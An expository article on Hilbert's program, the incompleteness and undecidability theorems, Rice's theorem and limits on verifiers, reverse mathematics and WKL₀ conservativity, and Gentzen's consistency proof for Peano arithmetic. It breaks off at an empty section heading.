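# Partial successes after impossibility theorems, from Hilbert's program to AI verification

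## What did Hilbert want, and what did Gödel and Turing rule out?

In the early 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) proposed a plan for securing the foundations of mathematics, now known as Hilbert's program. He wanted mathematicians to express their whole subject in exact axioms and rules, and then to prove, by reasoning so elementary that nobody could doubt it, that these never lead to a contradiction. He and his school also looked for a mechanical procedure that would settle any mathematical question. Between 1931 and 1936 Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved theorems showing that both goals were impossible, at least in the form Hilbert's school gave them. Logicians later achieved weaker versions of both. Turing's results concern computing machines in general, so they also bear on what anyone can verify about an AI system.

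Hilbert was worried by the contradictions that mathematicians had found in set theory around 1900. In the most famous, Bertrand Russell's, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly when it is not. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, and for a time Hilbert's own former student Hermann Weyl, responded by rejecting much of the usual reasoning about infinite collections. Hilbert thought giving up so much was absurd. He wanted to keep all of that reasoning and prove that it could not lead to a contradiction. For geometry he already had a relative proof, which interprets points as pairs of real numbers so that any contradiction in geometry becomes a contradiction in the theory of real numbers. But this only reduced the problem to arithmetic, and there was no more basic theory to reduce arithmetic to, so it needed a direct proof.

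### Formal systems and the two goals

A formal system has an exact language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The main rule in Hilbert's systems derives B from A and "A implies B". A machine must be able to check whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule, so it can also check any proposed proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which has axioms for adding 1, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction. Induction is the principle that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every natural number.

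A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is deductively complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, so showing that no proof ends in 0 = 1 is enough to establish consistency. Hilbert saw an opportunity in this, because it turned the claim that infinitary mathematics is safe into a claim about finite strings of symbols.

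The other goal was to solve the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed it in their 1928 textbook for what is now called first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists" applied to objects. They wanted a procedure that determines, in finitely many steps, whether a given formula is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. By a theorem Gödel proved in 1929, this is the same as determining whether the formula is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* gives two reasons the problem mattered so much. A mathematician who fails to find a proof can't be sure that none exists, and a decision procedure would remove that uncertainty. It would also settle consistency, since one could use it to check whether 0 = 1 is provable.

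Some mathematicians in the 1920s believed that no general decision procedure existed. John von Neumann, who worked on Hilbert's program, thought so but had no idea how to prove it. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy said the absence of such a procedure was fortunate, because otherwise mathematicians would have nothing left to do. Hilbert's own statements varied. In *On the infinite*, Hilbert (1926) repeated his conviction that every mathematical problem has a solution, but conceded that no general method for finding the solutions exists. He claimed only that his theory could show that it is consistent to assume every problem is solvable. Two years later, he and Ackermann were treating a general decision procedure as a difficult open problem on which they were making progress.

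### Finitary reasoning

A consistency proof is worth little if it relies on the methods in doubt. Hilbert therefore restricted the proof to finitary reasoning, which deals with concrete finite objects and never treats an infinite totality as completed. His basic objects were rows of strokes, such as 1, 11 and 111. For Hilbert, "2 + 3 = 3 + 2" means that writing 11 and then 111 gives the same row as writing 111 and then 11, which one can see directly. Formulas and proofs are also finite rows of signs, so the same kind of reasoning applies to them.

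Existence claims show where the boundary of finitary mathematics lies. Hilbert took the largest prime then known, a number p of 39 digits, and considered the statement that some prime lies between p + 1 and p! + 1 (p! is the product of all whole numbers up to p). This statement is finitary because "there exists" merely abbreviates a very long but finite list of alternatives (p + 1 is prime, or p + 2 is, and so on up to p! + 1). Without the upper limit, the statement "there exists a prime greater than p", taken on its own, ranges over infinitely many numbers. Although it is weaker than the first statement and follows from it, Hilbert counted the step as a leap into the infinite.

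A finitist can assert a general statement such as n + 1 = 1 + n, understood as a claim about whatever numeral n someone produces. The finitist cannot meaningfully deny it, because the denial would assert that a counterexample exists without limiting where to look for it. Consistency is a general statement of the same kind, namely that no given list of formulas is a proof of 0 = 1.

Hilbert explained finitary reasoning by examples and never drew its exact boundary. The usual formal stand-in is primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA. It allows definitions by primitive recursion, which give a function's value at 0 and a rule for getting from its value at n to its value at n + 1. Multiplication, for example, is defined by 0 × m = 0 and (n + 1) × m = (n × m) + m. PRA permits induction only for formulas without "for all" or "there exists". The philosopher William Tait argued in 1981 that finitary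 reasoning coincides with PRA, on the ground that PRA contains just what any non-trivial reasoning about numbers presupposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes objections from both sides. Charles Parsons would admit less, excluding even exponentiation, while Georg Kreisel's analysis admits everything provable in PA. Hilbert and his chief collaborator, Paul Bernays, also used some methods beyond primitive recursion in consistency proofs that they regarded as finitary. Identifying finitary reasoning with PRA is thus a well-argued convention, and the impossibility result below does not depend on the exact boundary.

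### Real and ideal statements

Hilbert (1927), in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, called the finitary statements "real" and the others "ideal". "2 + 3 = 3 + 2" is real because calculation verifies it directly, while "There exists a prime greater than p", with no limit on the search, is ideal. He compared ideal statements to the imaginary numbers, which algebraists had added to the ordinary ones to simplify the theory of equations. He held that ideal statements need no finitary meaning of their own, provided that adding them never causes a contradiction among the real ones. He also likened them to the laws of physics, for which experiments can check only certain consequences.

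He also showed what a consistency proof would achieve, using Fermat's last theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone proves the theorem by ideal methods, and suppose there is a finitary proof that those methods are consistent. If a sceptic produced four numbers that satisfied the equation, calculation would confirm this, and the formal system could reproduce the calculation as a proof. But the ideal proof lets the same system prove that these numbers do not satisfy the equation. The consistency proof rules out this contradiction, so the sceptic's numbers cannot exist. Every step of this argument is finitary, so a finitary consistency proof would turn an ideal proof of any such general statement into a finitary one. In modern terms, ideal mathematics would be conservative over finitary mathematics for these statements,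 meaning that finitary reasoning could prove any of them that ideal methods could.

By 1928 Hilbert believed the work was nearly finished. He told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna that Ackermann and von Neumann had proved the consistency of number theory, and that the proof for analysis, the theory of the real numbers, lacked only one elementary lemma.

### Gödel's two theorems

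Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. The version J. Barkley Rosser published in 1936 applies to any consistent formal system F that can carry out a modest amount of arithmetic with addition and multiplication. Every such system is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a sentence that F neither proves nor refutes.

First, Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, using a mechanical procedure to convert each formula to its code and back. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. F can do calculations, so it contains a formula Prf(x, y) that holds when x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y, and F correctly proves or refutes every instance of Prf(x, y).

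Second, for any property A that the language can express, one can construct a sentence D such that F proves "D if and only if A holds of the code of D". Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of the code of what results from putting the number x into the formula with code x". B has its own code, b, and putting b into B gives the required sentence D, which is B(b). If A is the property of having no proof in F, this construction gives a sentence G for which F proves "G if and only if no number codes a proof of G in F". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against taking literally the popular description of G as a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, because the construction yields only an equivalence in truth value.

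Third, suppose F proved G. That proof would have a code number, and F would prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of G. F would therefore prove that G has a proof, which is equivalent to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Suppose instead that F refuted G. F would then prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. Consistency alone does not rule this out, so Gödel assumed slightly more, and Rosser later removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence. If F is consistent, G is true, because G has no proof in F and is equivalent to the statement that it has none. Adding G to the axioms does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

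The second theorem builds on the first half of that argument, which showed that if F is consistent, then G has no proof. This reasoning is about codes, so it can be formalized in F if F includes a little more arithmetic. Write Cons(F) for the arithmetical sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F". Then F proves "if Cons(F), then G". If F also proved Cons(F), it would prove G, which is impossible for a consistent F by the first theorem. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, at least when Cons(F) expresses consistency in the standard way.

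The second theorem creates a problem for Hilbert's plan. Let T be a system for a large part of mathematics, and suppose there is a finitary proof that T is consistent. If T is strong enough to express finitary reasoning, one can translate that proof line by line into a proof of Cons(T) in T, which the theorem rules out. PRA cannot prove Cons(T) either, since T already includes PRA's weak methods and much more.

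The argument has one premise that is not a theorem: all finitary reasoning can be formalized in T. In 1931 neither Gödel nor Bernays considered this settled. In *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover 2026), the logician Rachael Alvir recalls her shock at finding that Gödel expressly denied any conflict with Hilbert's standpoint in his original paper. Gödel had changed his mind by 1933, at least informally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert’s Program?*, he credited Turing's precise definition of a formal system with convincing him that the refutation was fully general. Since about 1934 almost all logicians have agreed that PA can formalize every method Hilbert's school had accepted as finitary. Gerhard Gentzen did prove PA consistent in 1936, but he used a principle that PA cannot prove.

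The logician Craig Smoryński has argued that Gödel's first theorem was already enough to defeat Hilbert's program. G is a general statement about numbers of the kind that a finitist can assert. Ideal mathematics proves the G of a system of finitary mathematics, but the system itself does not, so conservativity fails. Michael Detlefsen replied that a Hilbertian never needed conservativity, only the assurance that ideal mathematics proves nothing that conflicts with the real part. That seems a fair defense of some program, but Hilbert promised more in his own treatment of Fermat's theorem.

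### Halting and Rice's theorem

Gödel had shown that no single system proves or refutes everything, but there might still have been a mechanical test for whether a given sentence is provable, refutable or neither. Ruling out such a test required a definition of "mechanical", and Church and Turing each gave one in 1936. Turing's definition used an idealized computing machine with an unlimited tape, and it covers everything an ordinary computer program does.

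The best-known result of this kind is that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If a program H could do this, we could write a program q that takes a program p as its input and uses H to find out whether p would halt when given its own text. q then loops forever if p would halt, and stops if p would not. When run on its own text, q would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist.

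Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that his paper contains neither the problem nor the familiar proof. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, and he proved, among other things, that no method can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the familiar proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

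The decision problem is unsolvable because the halting problem is. The website Theorem of the Day sketches how to write, for any machine and input, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine halts on that input. A general test for provability would therefore also be a test for halting.

H. G. Rice generalized the point to nearly every question about what programs do. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". This means that if some programs have a given property of input-output behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text. For example, the Open Logic Project, an open textbook, notes that it is easy to decide whether a program has more than 22 lines,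 but that whether it ever outputs an even number is undecidable in general.

The proof converts a test for behavior into a test for halting. Suppose a procedure D decides the property. Assume that a program that never produces any output lacks the property (if such a program has it, we use the opposite property instead), and let r be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program p halts on input x, we build a new program that, on any input, first runs p on x, discards the result, and then behaves like r. If p halts on x, the new program behaves like r and so has the property. If p runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks the property. Applying D to the new program would therefore tell us whether p halts on x, which no procedure can do for every program and input.

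### What the theorems leave open

These results are narrower than proofs that certain facts are unknowable. Turing proved that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. For any one program, a correct procedure trivially exists, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is right. Someone still has to find out which, and people often do that by ordinary proof.

Gödel's theorems are similarly relative, but to a system instead of a procedure. Consider a program that searches through all the proofs of PA and stops if it finds one of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does. Standard set theory, which is much stronger, proves it easily. Any sentence that one system can neither prove nor refute is provable in some other system, if only one that adds the sentence as an axiom. But adding it as an axiom gives nobody a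 reason to believe it. There are also arithmetical truths that even standard set theory does not prove, and mathematicians currently have no generally accepted method for proving those. Anyone who wants a proof that a system cannot supply must therefore assume something more and defend that assumption.

Some whole theories do have a decision procedure, including arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Turing himself came to think that many lesser decision problems, often solvable, had replaced the single unsolvable one.

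The same limits can be stated in terms of verifiers, for programs or anything else one might want to check. A verifier takes a system and a specification, an exact statement of the desired property, and either approves the system or does not. A sound verifier never approves a system that lacks the property. A complete verifier approves every system that has it. Either kind is trivial to build alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Rice's theorem implies that for any nontrivial property of program behavior, no verifier that always reaches a verdict is both sound and complete.

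Giving a verifier more time helps with some properties but not others. We can verify that a program halts by running it and approving it when it stops. This method is sound and complete, though it may never return an answer on a program that does not halt. No such method exists for verifying that a program never prints a certain symbol. If one did, we could run it alongside the program. Eventually either the verifier would approve the program or the symbol would appear, which would decide the question Turing proved undecidable. Many safety requirements have this form, that something never happens.

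Anyone who still wants assurance has to settle for less than a verdict on every case from a single set of unquestioned assumptions. A restricted guarantee is a proof that covers only a stated class of systems, inputs or claims, as a decision procedure for arithmetic with addition alone does. A relative guarantee is a proof that depends on a stated assumption, such as Gentzen's proof of the consistency of PA. A graded guarantee gives a degree or a bound instead of an unqualified yes, for example that no proof shorter than a given length ends in a contradiction.

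## How much of mathematics could still be reduced to finitary reasoning?

Gödel's theorems rule out a finitary justification of all infinitary mathematics, but they leave open how much of it can be justified that way. Stephen Simpson's *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (1988) argued that a large part can. Simpson followed Tait in identifying finitary reasoning with PRA, and he used second-order arithmetic to represent infinitary mathematics. He then asked how much mathematics one can develop in the parts of second-order arithmetic that are conservative over PRA for general statements about numbers, such as Fermat's last theorem.

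### Weak König's lemma

Second-order arithmetic extends PA with variables for sets of natural numbers. This is enough for most of classical analysis, because one can code a pair of numbers as a single number, a fraction as a pair, and a real number as a set that codes a sequence of fractions converging to it. The language cannot refer directly to uncountable structures, so some theorems must be restricted to countable structures, or to "separable" spaces, in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point.

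The full system has axioms asserting that every set definable in its language exists. Weaker systems keep only some of these axioms. RCA₀, the usual starting point, guarantees the existence only of sets for which a program can decide whether any given number belongs. It allows induction only for properties of the form "there exists a number such that ...", where calculation can check the condition after "such that". Its axioms would all be true if only computable sets existed.

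The system WKL₀ adds one axiom to RCA₀, weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree has a path. A tree here is a set of finite sequences of 0s and 1s that contains every initial part of each of its members, so if 011 is in the tree, then 01 and 0 are too. A path is an infinite sequence whose finite initial parts all belong to the tree.

The usual proof of the lemma builds a path one digit at a time. The tree contains infinitely many sequences, so infinitely many of them start with 0 or infinitely many start with 1. The path begins with a digit that infinitely many sequences start with, and each later digit is chosen in the same way from the sequences that extend the path so far. This shows that a path exists but gives no method for finding one, since inspecting a finite part of the tree may never reveal which side is infinite. Stephen Kleene constructed an infinite tree whose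 sequences can be recognized by a program, although no program can generate any of its paths. The lemma would therefore be false if only computable sets existed, so it cannot be proved in RCA₀, and in Hilbert's terms it is an ideal statement.

### The conservation theorem

Harvey Friedman, who introduced WKL₀ in the 1970s, proved that it is conservative over PRA for all statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is a relation that can be checked by calculation. The statement that there are infinitely many primes has this form (for every x there is a prime y greater than x). So does the statement that a certain program halts on every input, with y as the number of steps. Fermat's last theorem also counts, as a special case that needs no y. A claim that something happens only finitely often usually does not count, because it says that there is a bound y such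 that the thing does not happen for any x beyond y, which puts the quantifiers in the other order.

Suppose a mathematician uses real numbers, continuous functions and paths through infinite trees to prove, in WKL₀, a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where x and y are natural numbers and R is primitive recursive. By Friedman's theorem, PRA also proves the statement, without mentioning any infinite object. The PRA proof also yields a primitive recursive function that calculates a suitable y from each x. So if WKL₀ proves that a program halts on every input, the program's running time has a primitive recursive bound.

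One proof of the theorem combines results of Leo Harrington and Charles Parsons. Suppose RCA₀ does not prove some sentence S that is only about numbers. By Gödel's 1929 theorem, there is then a structure in which the axioms of RCA₀ hold and S is false. Harrington showed how to add sets to such a structure until every infinite tree has a path, without changing its numbers. The axioms of WKL₀ then hold, and S is still false because it is only about numbers, so WKL₀ does not prove S either. This reduces WKL₀ to RCA₀ for statements about numbers, and Parsons had already reduced RCA₀ to PRA for statements of the form "for every x there is a y".

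Harrington's argument uses infinite structures, which is a problem for anyone with Hilbert's aims. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (Eastaugh, 2018) explains that it would be circular to use ideal methods to show that ideal methods are acceptable. In 1985 Wilfried Sieg removed the circularity by giving a primitive recursive procedure that converts any WKL₀ proof of a statement of this form into a PRA proof of the same statement. PRA itself can prove that the procedure works.

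### Finding the axioms a theorem needs

The conservation theorem matters because WKL₀ proves theorems that PRA does not, including, as Simpson and others showed, many central theorems of analysis and algebra. One is the Heine–Borel theorem, which states that if a sequence of open intervals covers a closed bounded interval, then finitely many of them cover it. WKL₀ also proves that a continuous function on such an interval has a maximum and an integral, and that every countable commutative ring has a prime ideal. It proves the Hahn–Banach theorem for separable spaces, which functional analysts use to extend linear functions from part of a space to the whole. It can also formalize contour integration, a technique from complex analysis that number theorists use to study the primes. By the conservation theorem, any result of the form "for every x there is a y" that number theorists obtain in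 this way also has an elementary proof in PRA.

Logicians identified many of these theorems through reverse mathematics, a research program that Friedman began in the mid-1970s to find exactly which axioms a theorem needs. Simpson and his students developed the program. Mathematicians ordinarily derive theorems from axioms. In reverse mathematics, they also try to derive the axiom from the theorem, using only a weak base system, usually RCA₀, to do so. If both derivations succeed, the theorem and the axiom are equivalent over the base system, and no weaker axiom would be enough to prove the theorem.

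Simpson's main example is the theorem that the differential equation y′ = f(x, y) with y(0) = 0 has a solution on some interval around 0 if f is continuous near (0, 0). The textbook proof relies on the Ascoli lemma, which extracts a convergent subsequence from a suitable sequence of functions. The lemma is provable in the system ACA₀, which includes all of PA and guarantees a set for every property definable by quantifying over numbers. Since PA proves that PRA is consistent, ACA₀ is not conservative over PRA, so the textbook proof gives no finitary reduction.

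To find out whether the existence theorem needs ACA₀, Simpson first derived the axioms of ACA₀ from the Ascoli lemma, which showed that nothing weaker than ACA₀ can prove the lemma. He then tried and failed to derive them from the theorem itself, which suggested that the theorem might need less. He eventually found a proof in WKL₀, which is much harder than the textbook proof because it has to avoid the Ascoli lemma. Finally, he derived weak König's lemma from the theorem, so the theorem needs exactly WKL₀. It is therefore reducible to finitary reasoning, even though its usual proof is not.

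A computable counterexample often shows why a theorem needs a stronger axiom. For the Heine–Borel theorem, *From foundations to applications* (Eastaugh, 2026) describes a computable sequence of open intervals that covers every computable real number between 0 and 1, although the region covered has total length less than 1. If only computable numbers existed, these intervals would cover every number between 0 and 1. But any finite number of them would leave a gap containing fractions, which are computable. The Heine–Borel theorem would then be false, so RCA₀ cannot prove it.

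The same method shows that some familiar theorems are beyond any finitary reduction, including the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit. A computer can run all programs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, in parallel and keep a running total that starts at 0 and grows by 1/2ⁿ when program n halts. The total never exceeds 1, so the theorem implies that it has a limit. But anyone who could calculate that limit to any accuracy could solve the halting problem. To find out whether program n halts, they would wait until the total was less than 1/2ⁿ below the limit. If program n had not halted by then, it never would, because its halting would push the total past the limit. Over RCA₀, the theorem is equivalent to ACA₀, so adding it to RCA₀ would make it possible to prove the consistency of PRA, which PRA cannot prove.

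### How much is covered

Simpson wrote that he "would estimate" that at least 85% of existing mathematics can be formalized in WKL₀ or in stronger systems that are also conservative over PRA for statements of the form "for every x there is a y". He excluded highly set-theoretical topics. The figure is an expert's guess, as he did not count theorems or papers or say how to measure a share of mathematics. He reasoned that many branches depend on a few nonconstructive existence theorems, and once WKL₀ proves these or a reasonable substitute, the rest follows routinely. This makes a high figure believable for analysis and countable algebra, but it does not support 85% over, say, 70%.

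The reducible part has since grown. Simpson and his student D. K. Brown added a strong form of the Baire category theorem to WKL₀. The larger system proves further theorems of functional analysis and also has a finitary reduction to PRA.

Ramsey's theorem for pairs was a harder case. It states that if every pair of natural numbers is colored red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same color. The corresponding theorem for triples is equivalent to ACA₀ and so is not reducible, and for decades nobody knew whether the same was true for pairs. David Seetapun and Theodore Slaman proved that the theorem for pairs is weaker than ACA₀. Patey and Yokoyama (2016), in *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors*, then proved that adding it to WKL₀ leaves the system conservative over PRA for the same statements as before. Their result is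 useful in computer science, where some tools for proving that programs halt rely on a weak version of the theorem. The full set of the theorem's arithmetical consequences is still unknown, according to *Low-like basis theorems for Ramsey's theorem for pairs in first-order arithmetic* (2026).

A more recent extension so far has only an infinitary proof. Pakhomov (2026), in *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀*, added a reflection principle to WKL₀. For any formula and any chosen set, the principle provides a countable collection of sets that contains the chosen set. For members of this collection, the formula is true within the collection exactly when it is true among all sets. Similar principles in set theory let mathematicians treat something as large as the collection of all groups as a single object. Pakhomov had not expected such a strong principle to be conservative.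 He found the result in collaboration with Anthropic's model Fable 5, which suggested building the required structures as uncountably long chains. The extended system is conservative over PRA for statements of the form "for every x there is a y". But the best available proof assumes slightly more than the consistency of full second-order arithmetic, so a finitist cannot yet use the result. Friedman's theorem also lacked a finitary proof until Sieg gave one, and whether Pakhomov's has one is an open problem.

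### Objections

One complaint about Simpson's approach is that it is piecemeal. Hilbert wanted a single proof that would justify everything, but Simpson's approach requires logicians to re-prove theorems in special systems. Simpson admitted that his "plodding procedure" lacked the sweep of Hilbert's plan, but thought Gödel's theorem made this partly unavoidable. Another complaint is that proofs in WKL₀ can be much harder than the standard ones. Simpson replied that the gap is no wider than the one between eighteenth-century calculus with infinitesimals and Karl Weierstrass's rigorous version, which Hilbert had taken as a model. He also accepted that many standard theorems fall outside these systems, but said this only makes the realization of Hilbert's program partial.

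These replies seem fair as a defense of a partial success. But a mathematician whose proof uses the Ascoli lemma gets no finitary guarantee from WKL₀ until someone finds another proof. Sieg questioned the historical label and suggested that the project was closer to the views of Leopold Kronecker, a nineteenth-century critic of infinitary methods, than to Hilbert's. Simpson himself refused to count reductions to anything stronger than finitary reasoning as contributions to Hilbert's program.

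Some people find PRA too weak to capture finitary reasoning. Simpson replied that allowing somewhat faster-growing functions would not make significantly more theorems reducible. Those who find PRA too strong can use WKL₀*, which is conservative over a theory weaker than PRA. This system has less induction than WKL₀ but still proves many of the same theorems.

John Burgess raised a deeper difficulty in 2010. Tait's argument that PRA captures finitary reasoning is made from outside finitism. A finitist can accept the PRA axioms used in any particular proof, but cannot justify the system as a whole. From the conservation theorem, the finitist knows that a statement proved in WKL₀ also has a PRA proof. But to conclude that the statement is true without examining that proof, the finitist would need the general principle that everything PRA proves is true. Applied to 0 = 1, this principle amounts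 to the consistency of PRA, which PRA cannot prove. So the finitist has to convert each WKL₀ proof into a PRA proof and check the result.

Burgess also suggested working in WKL₀* to avoid this problem. Simpson (2000) points out in a mailing-list post, *Hilbert's program and RCF; dead white males*, that PRA proves WKL₀* consistent. Hilbert's argument about Fermat's theorem then applies to the whole system, so a finitist can trust every general statement about numbers that the system proves. WKL₀* includes the basics of analysis, elementary number theory and countable algebra. For that much mathematics, Hilbert's original goal of a finitary consistency proof has been achieved.

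### The length of finitary proofs

For the rest of WKL₀, converting a proof into a finitary one can make it extremely long. One system has speed-up over another if it has much shorter proofs of some of the theorems they share. Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović showed in *On Mathematical Instrumentalism* (2005) that PA with its induction restricted as in RCA₀ has super-exponential, or non-elementary, speed-up over PRA. This means that if the original proof has length n, no fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power n, bounds the length of the shortest PRA proof. WKL₀ includes this restricted form of PA, so it has the same speed-up. Some theorems with short proofs in WKL₀ therefore have finitary proofs that are far too long to write down, so a finitist who accepts Burgess's point cannot carry out the check for them in practice.

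Finitary proofs become enormously longer in the step from RCA₀ to PRA, which removes induction over statements that begin with an unbounded "there exists". Removing weak König's lemma, a principle about infinite trees, has a much smaller effect. Jeremy Avigad proved in the 1990s that a proof using the lemma can be converted into a proof in RCA₀ with at most a polynomial increase in length. *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂* (Le Houérou and Patey, 2026) gives a similar polynomial bound for removing Ramsey's theorem for pairs, over RCA₀ with one additional principle.

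## What did consistency proofs from stronger assumptions achieve?

Peano arithmetic (PA) as a whole has no finitary reduction, and any proof of its consistency must assume something that PA cannot prove. Gerhard Gentzen, a logician working with Bernays, found such a proof in the mid-1930s. His extra assumption is a single statement about finite objects. Logicians have since proved many other theories consistent in a similar way, but they still disagree about whether these proofs give more reason to trust arithmetic.

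### Gentzen's proof

To show that a process stops, one can attach a natural number to each stage and check that every step lowers it. A process that starts at n can then take at most n steps. Sometimes a single number is not enough. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) gives the example of a procedure that works out sums one unit at a time. If S(n) is the number after n, the procedure replaces x + S(y) with S(x + y), and x + 0 with x. The weight of each expression is a pair of numbers. The first is the number of plus signs, and the second is the total of the numerals directly to the right of a plus sign. To compare two pairs, one looks at the first numbers, and at the second numbers only if the first are equal.

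The expression 3 + (10 + 1) has weight (2, 1). The first step gives 3 + S(10 + 0), with weight (2, 0), and the next gives 3 + 11, with weight (1, 11). The second number rises from 0 to 11, but the pair is still smaller because the expression has one fewer plus sign. Eleven more steps bring the weight down to (1, 0), and a final step leaves 14.

Every descent through such pairs ends, because the second number can fall only finitely many times before the first must fall, and the first can fall only finitely many times. But a starting pair such as (2, 1) sets no limit on the number of steps, since the second number can become arbitrarily large whenever the first falls.

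Mathematicians measure orderings like this with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal is ω, and the pair (a, b) corresponds to ω·a + b. The ordering of all pairs has length ω², the ordering of all triples has length ω³, and a suitable ordering of all finite sequences has length ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the smallest one greater than all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

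Gentzen needed only finite names for ordinals, which set theorists define as infinite sets. Chow (2018) uses nested lists as names in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*. The empty list stands for 0, and a list with entries a, b and c, largest first, stands for ω^a + ω^b + ω^c. So (()) is 1, ((())) is ω and ((()())) is ω². A program can tell which of two lists stands for the larger ordinal by comparing their entries from left to right.

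Gentzen revised his proof several times. Bernays and Gödel discussed one version while crossing the Atlantic in September 1935 and objected that it relied on the fan theorem, a principle of intuitionistic mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*, they were mistaken. In the version that *Goodstein revisited* (2014) describes, Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA and gave a procedure for simplifying derivations.

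Suppose a derivation uses induction to get A(5) from A(0) and the fact that A(n) always implies A(n + 1). The procedure replaces the induction with five ordinary steps, from A(0) to A(1) and so on up to A(5). This can make the derivation longer, so the number of lines is not a good measure of progress. Gentzen therefore gave an induction a larger ordinal than any finite number of such steps, so replacing it lowers the ordinal of the whole derivation. Other parts of the procedure take lemmas that the derivation proves and then uses, and replace them with simpler ones.

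Suppose that some derivation ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gentzen showed that the procedure always turns it into another such derivation with a smaller ordinal. Repeating the procedure would therefore produce derivations whose ordinals descend forever. If no such descent below ε₀ is possible, PA is consistent.

### The assumption that goes beyond finitary reasoning

PRA can formalize this whole argument except for the claim that the descent must end. For that step, Gentzen needed only the assumption that no primitive recursive function lists ordinals below ε₀ that get smaller forever, which is weaker than ruling out every infinite descending sequence. Rathjen's *The Realm of Ordinal Analysis* states the result in terms of induction. PRA proves the consistency of PA if we add induction along the ordinals up to ε₀ for properties that a primitive recursive calculation can check.

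The names of the ordinals are finite, and comparing them is a finitary calculation, but it is doubtful whether finitary reasoning can establish that every descent ends. For each ordinal below ε₀, PA proves that every descent from it ends. These proofs build on one another as the ordinals' names become more deeply nested, and no single PA proof covers all of them. If one did, PA could complete Gentzen's argument and prove its own consistency. For the same reason, no ordinal smaller than ε₀ would have been enough for Gentzen.

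Logicians disagree about how far up the ordinals finitary reasoning extends. Tait identifies it with PRA, which puts the limit at ω^ω, whereas Gaisi Takeuti tried to justify induction up to ε₀ by finitary means. Hilbert's school had already gone beyond Tait's limit. Zach's *The Practice of Finitism* describes a consistency proof from Ackermann's dissertation, published in 1925, that uses induction up to ω^(ω^ω). Ackermann noticed the resemblance only after Gentzen's proof had appeared and Bernays had passed on a question from Gentzen about it. If Ackermann's proof was finitary, it is hard to explain why Gentzen's was not. But anyone who thinks that PA can formalize all finitary reasoning must place the limit below ε₀.

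### Ranking theories by their ordinals

Gentzen's result suggests measuring a theory's strength by the smallest ordinal α such that PRA with induction up to α proves the theory consistent. For PA, this ordinal is ε₀. Finding such ordinals is called ordinal analysis. Rathjen's *The art of ordinal analysis* explains that a theory's ordinal also determines which programs the theory can prove to halt on every input.

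Feferman and Kurt Schütte identified a larger ordinal, Γ₀, as the limit of predicative mathematics. Predicativists accept the set of all natural numbers but reject any definition of a set of numbers that refers to all such sets, including the one being defined. Weaver (2005) disputes that Γ₀ is the limit of predicative methods but agrees that predicativists can develop most of core mathematics. Proof theorists have since analyzed much stronger theories. For full second-order arithmetic, *Proofs that Modify Proofs* (2024) proves that suitable ordinal bounds exist but does not calculate them.

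The measure works only with a sensible choice of ordering. Georg Kreisel showed this with an ordering that can be built for any consistent theory T. It puts the natural numbers in their usual order unless some number k codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If one does, all the numbers after the first such k go below 0 in reverse order, forming an infinite descending sequence. Since T is consistent, there is no such k, and the ordering is the usual one, with length ω. Yet PRA with induction along this ordering proves that T is consistent, however strong T is, so by this measure every consistent theory would have an ordinal of at most ω.

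Kreisel's trick is to hide the consistency of T in the definition of the ordering. Rathjen doubts that any formal definition of a "natural" ordering could exclude every trick of this kind. In practice, proof theorists use orderings whose basic properties can be proved in very weak systems of arithmetic.

### Other relative proofs

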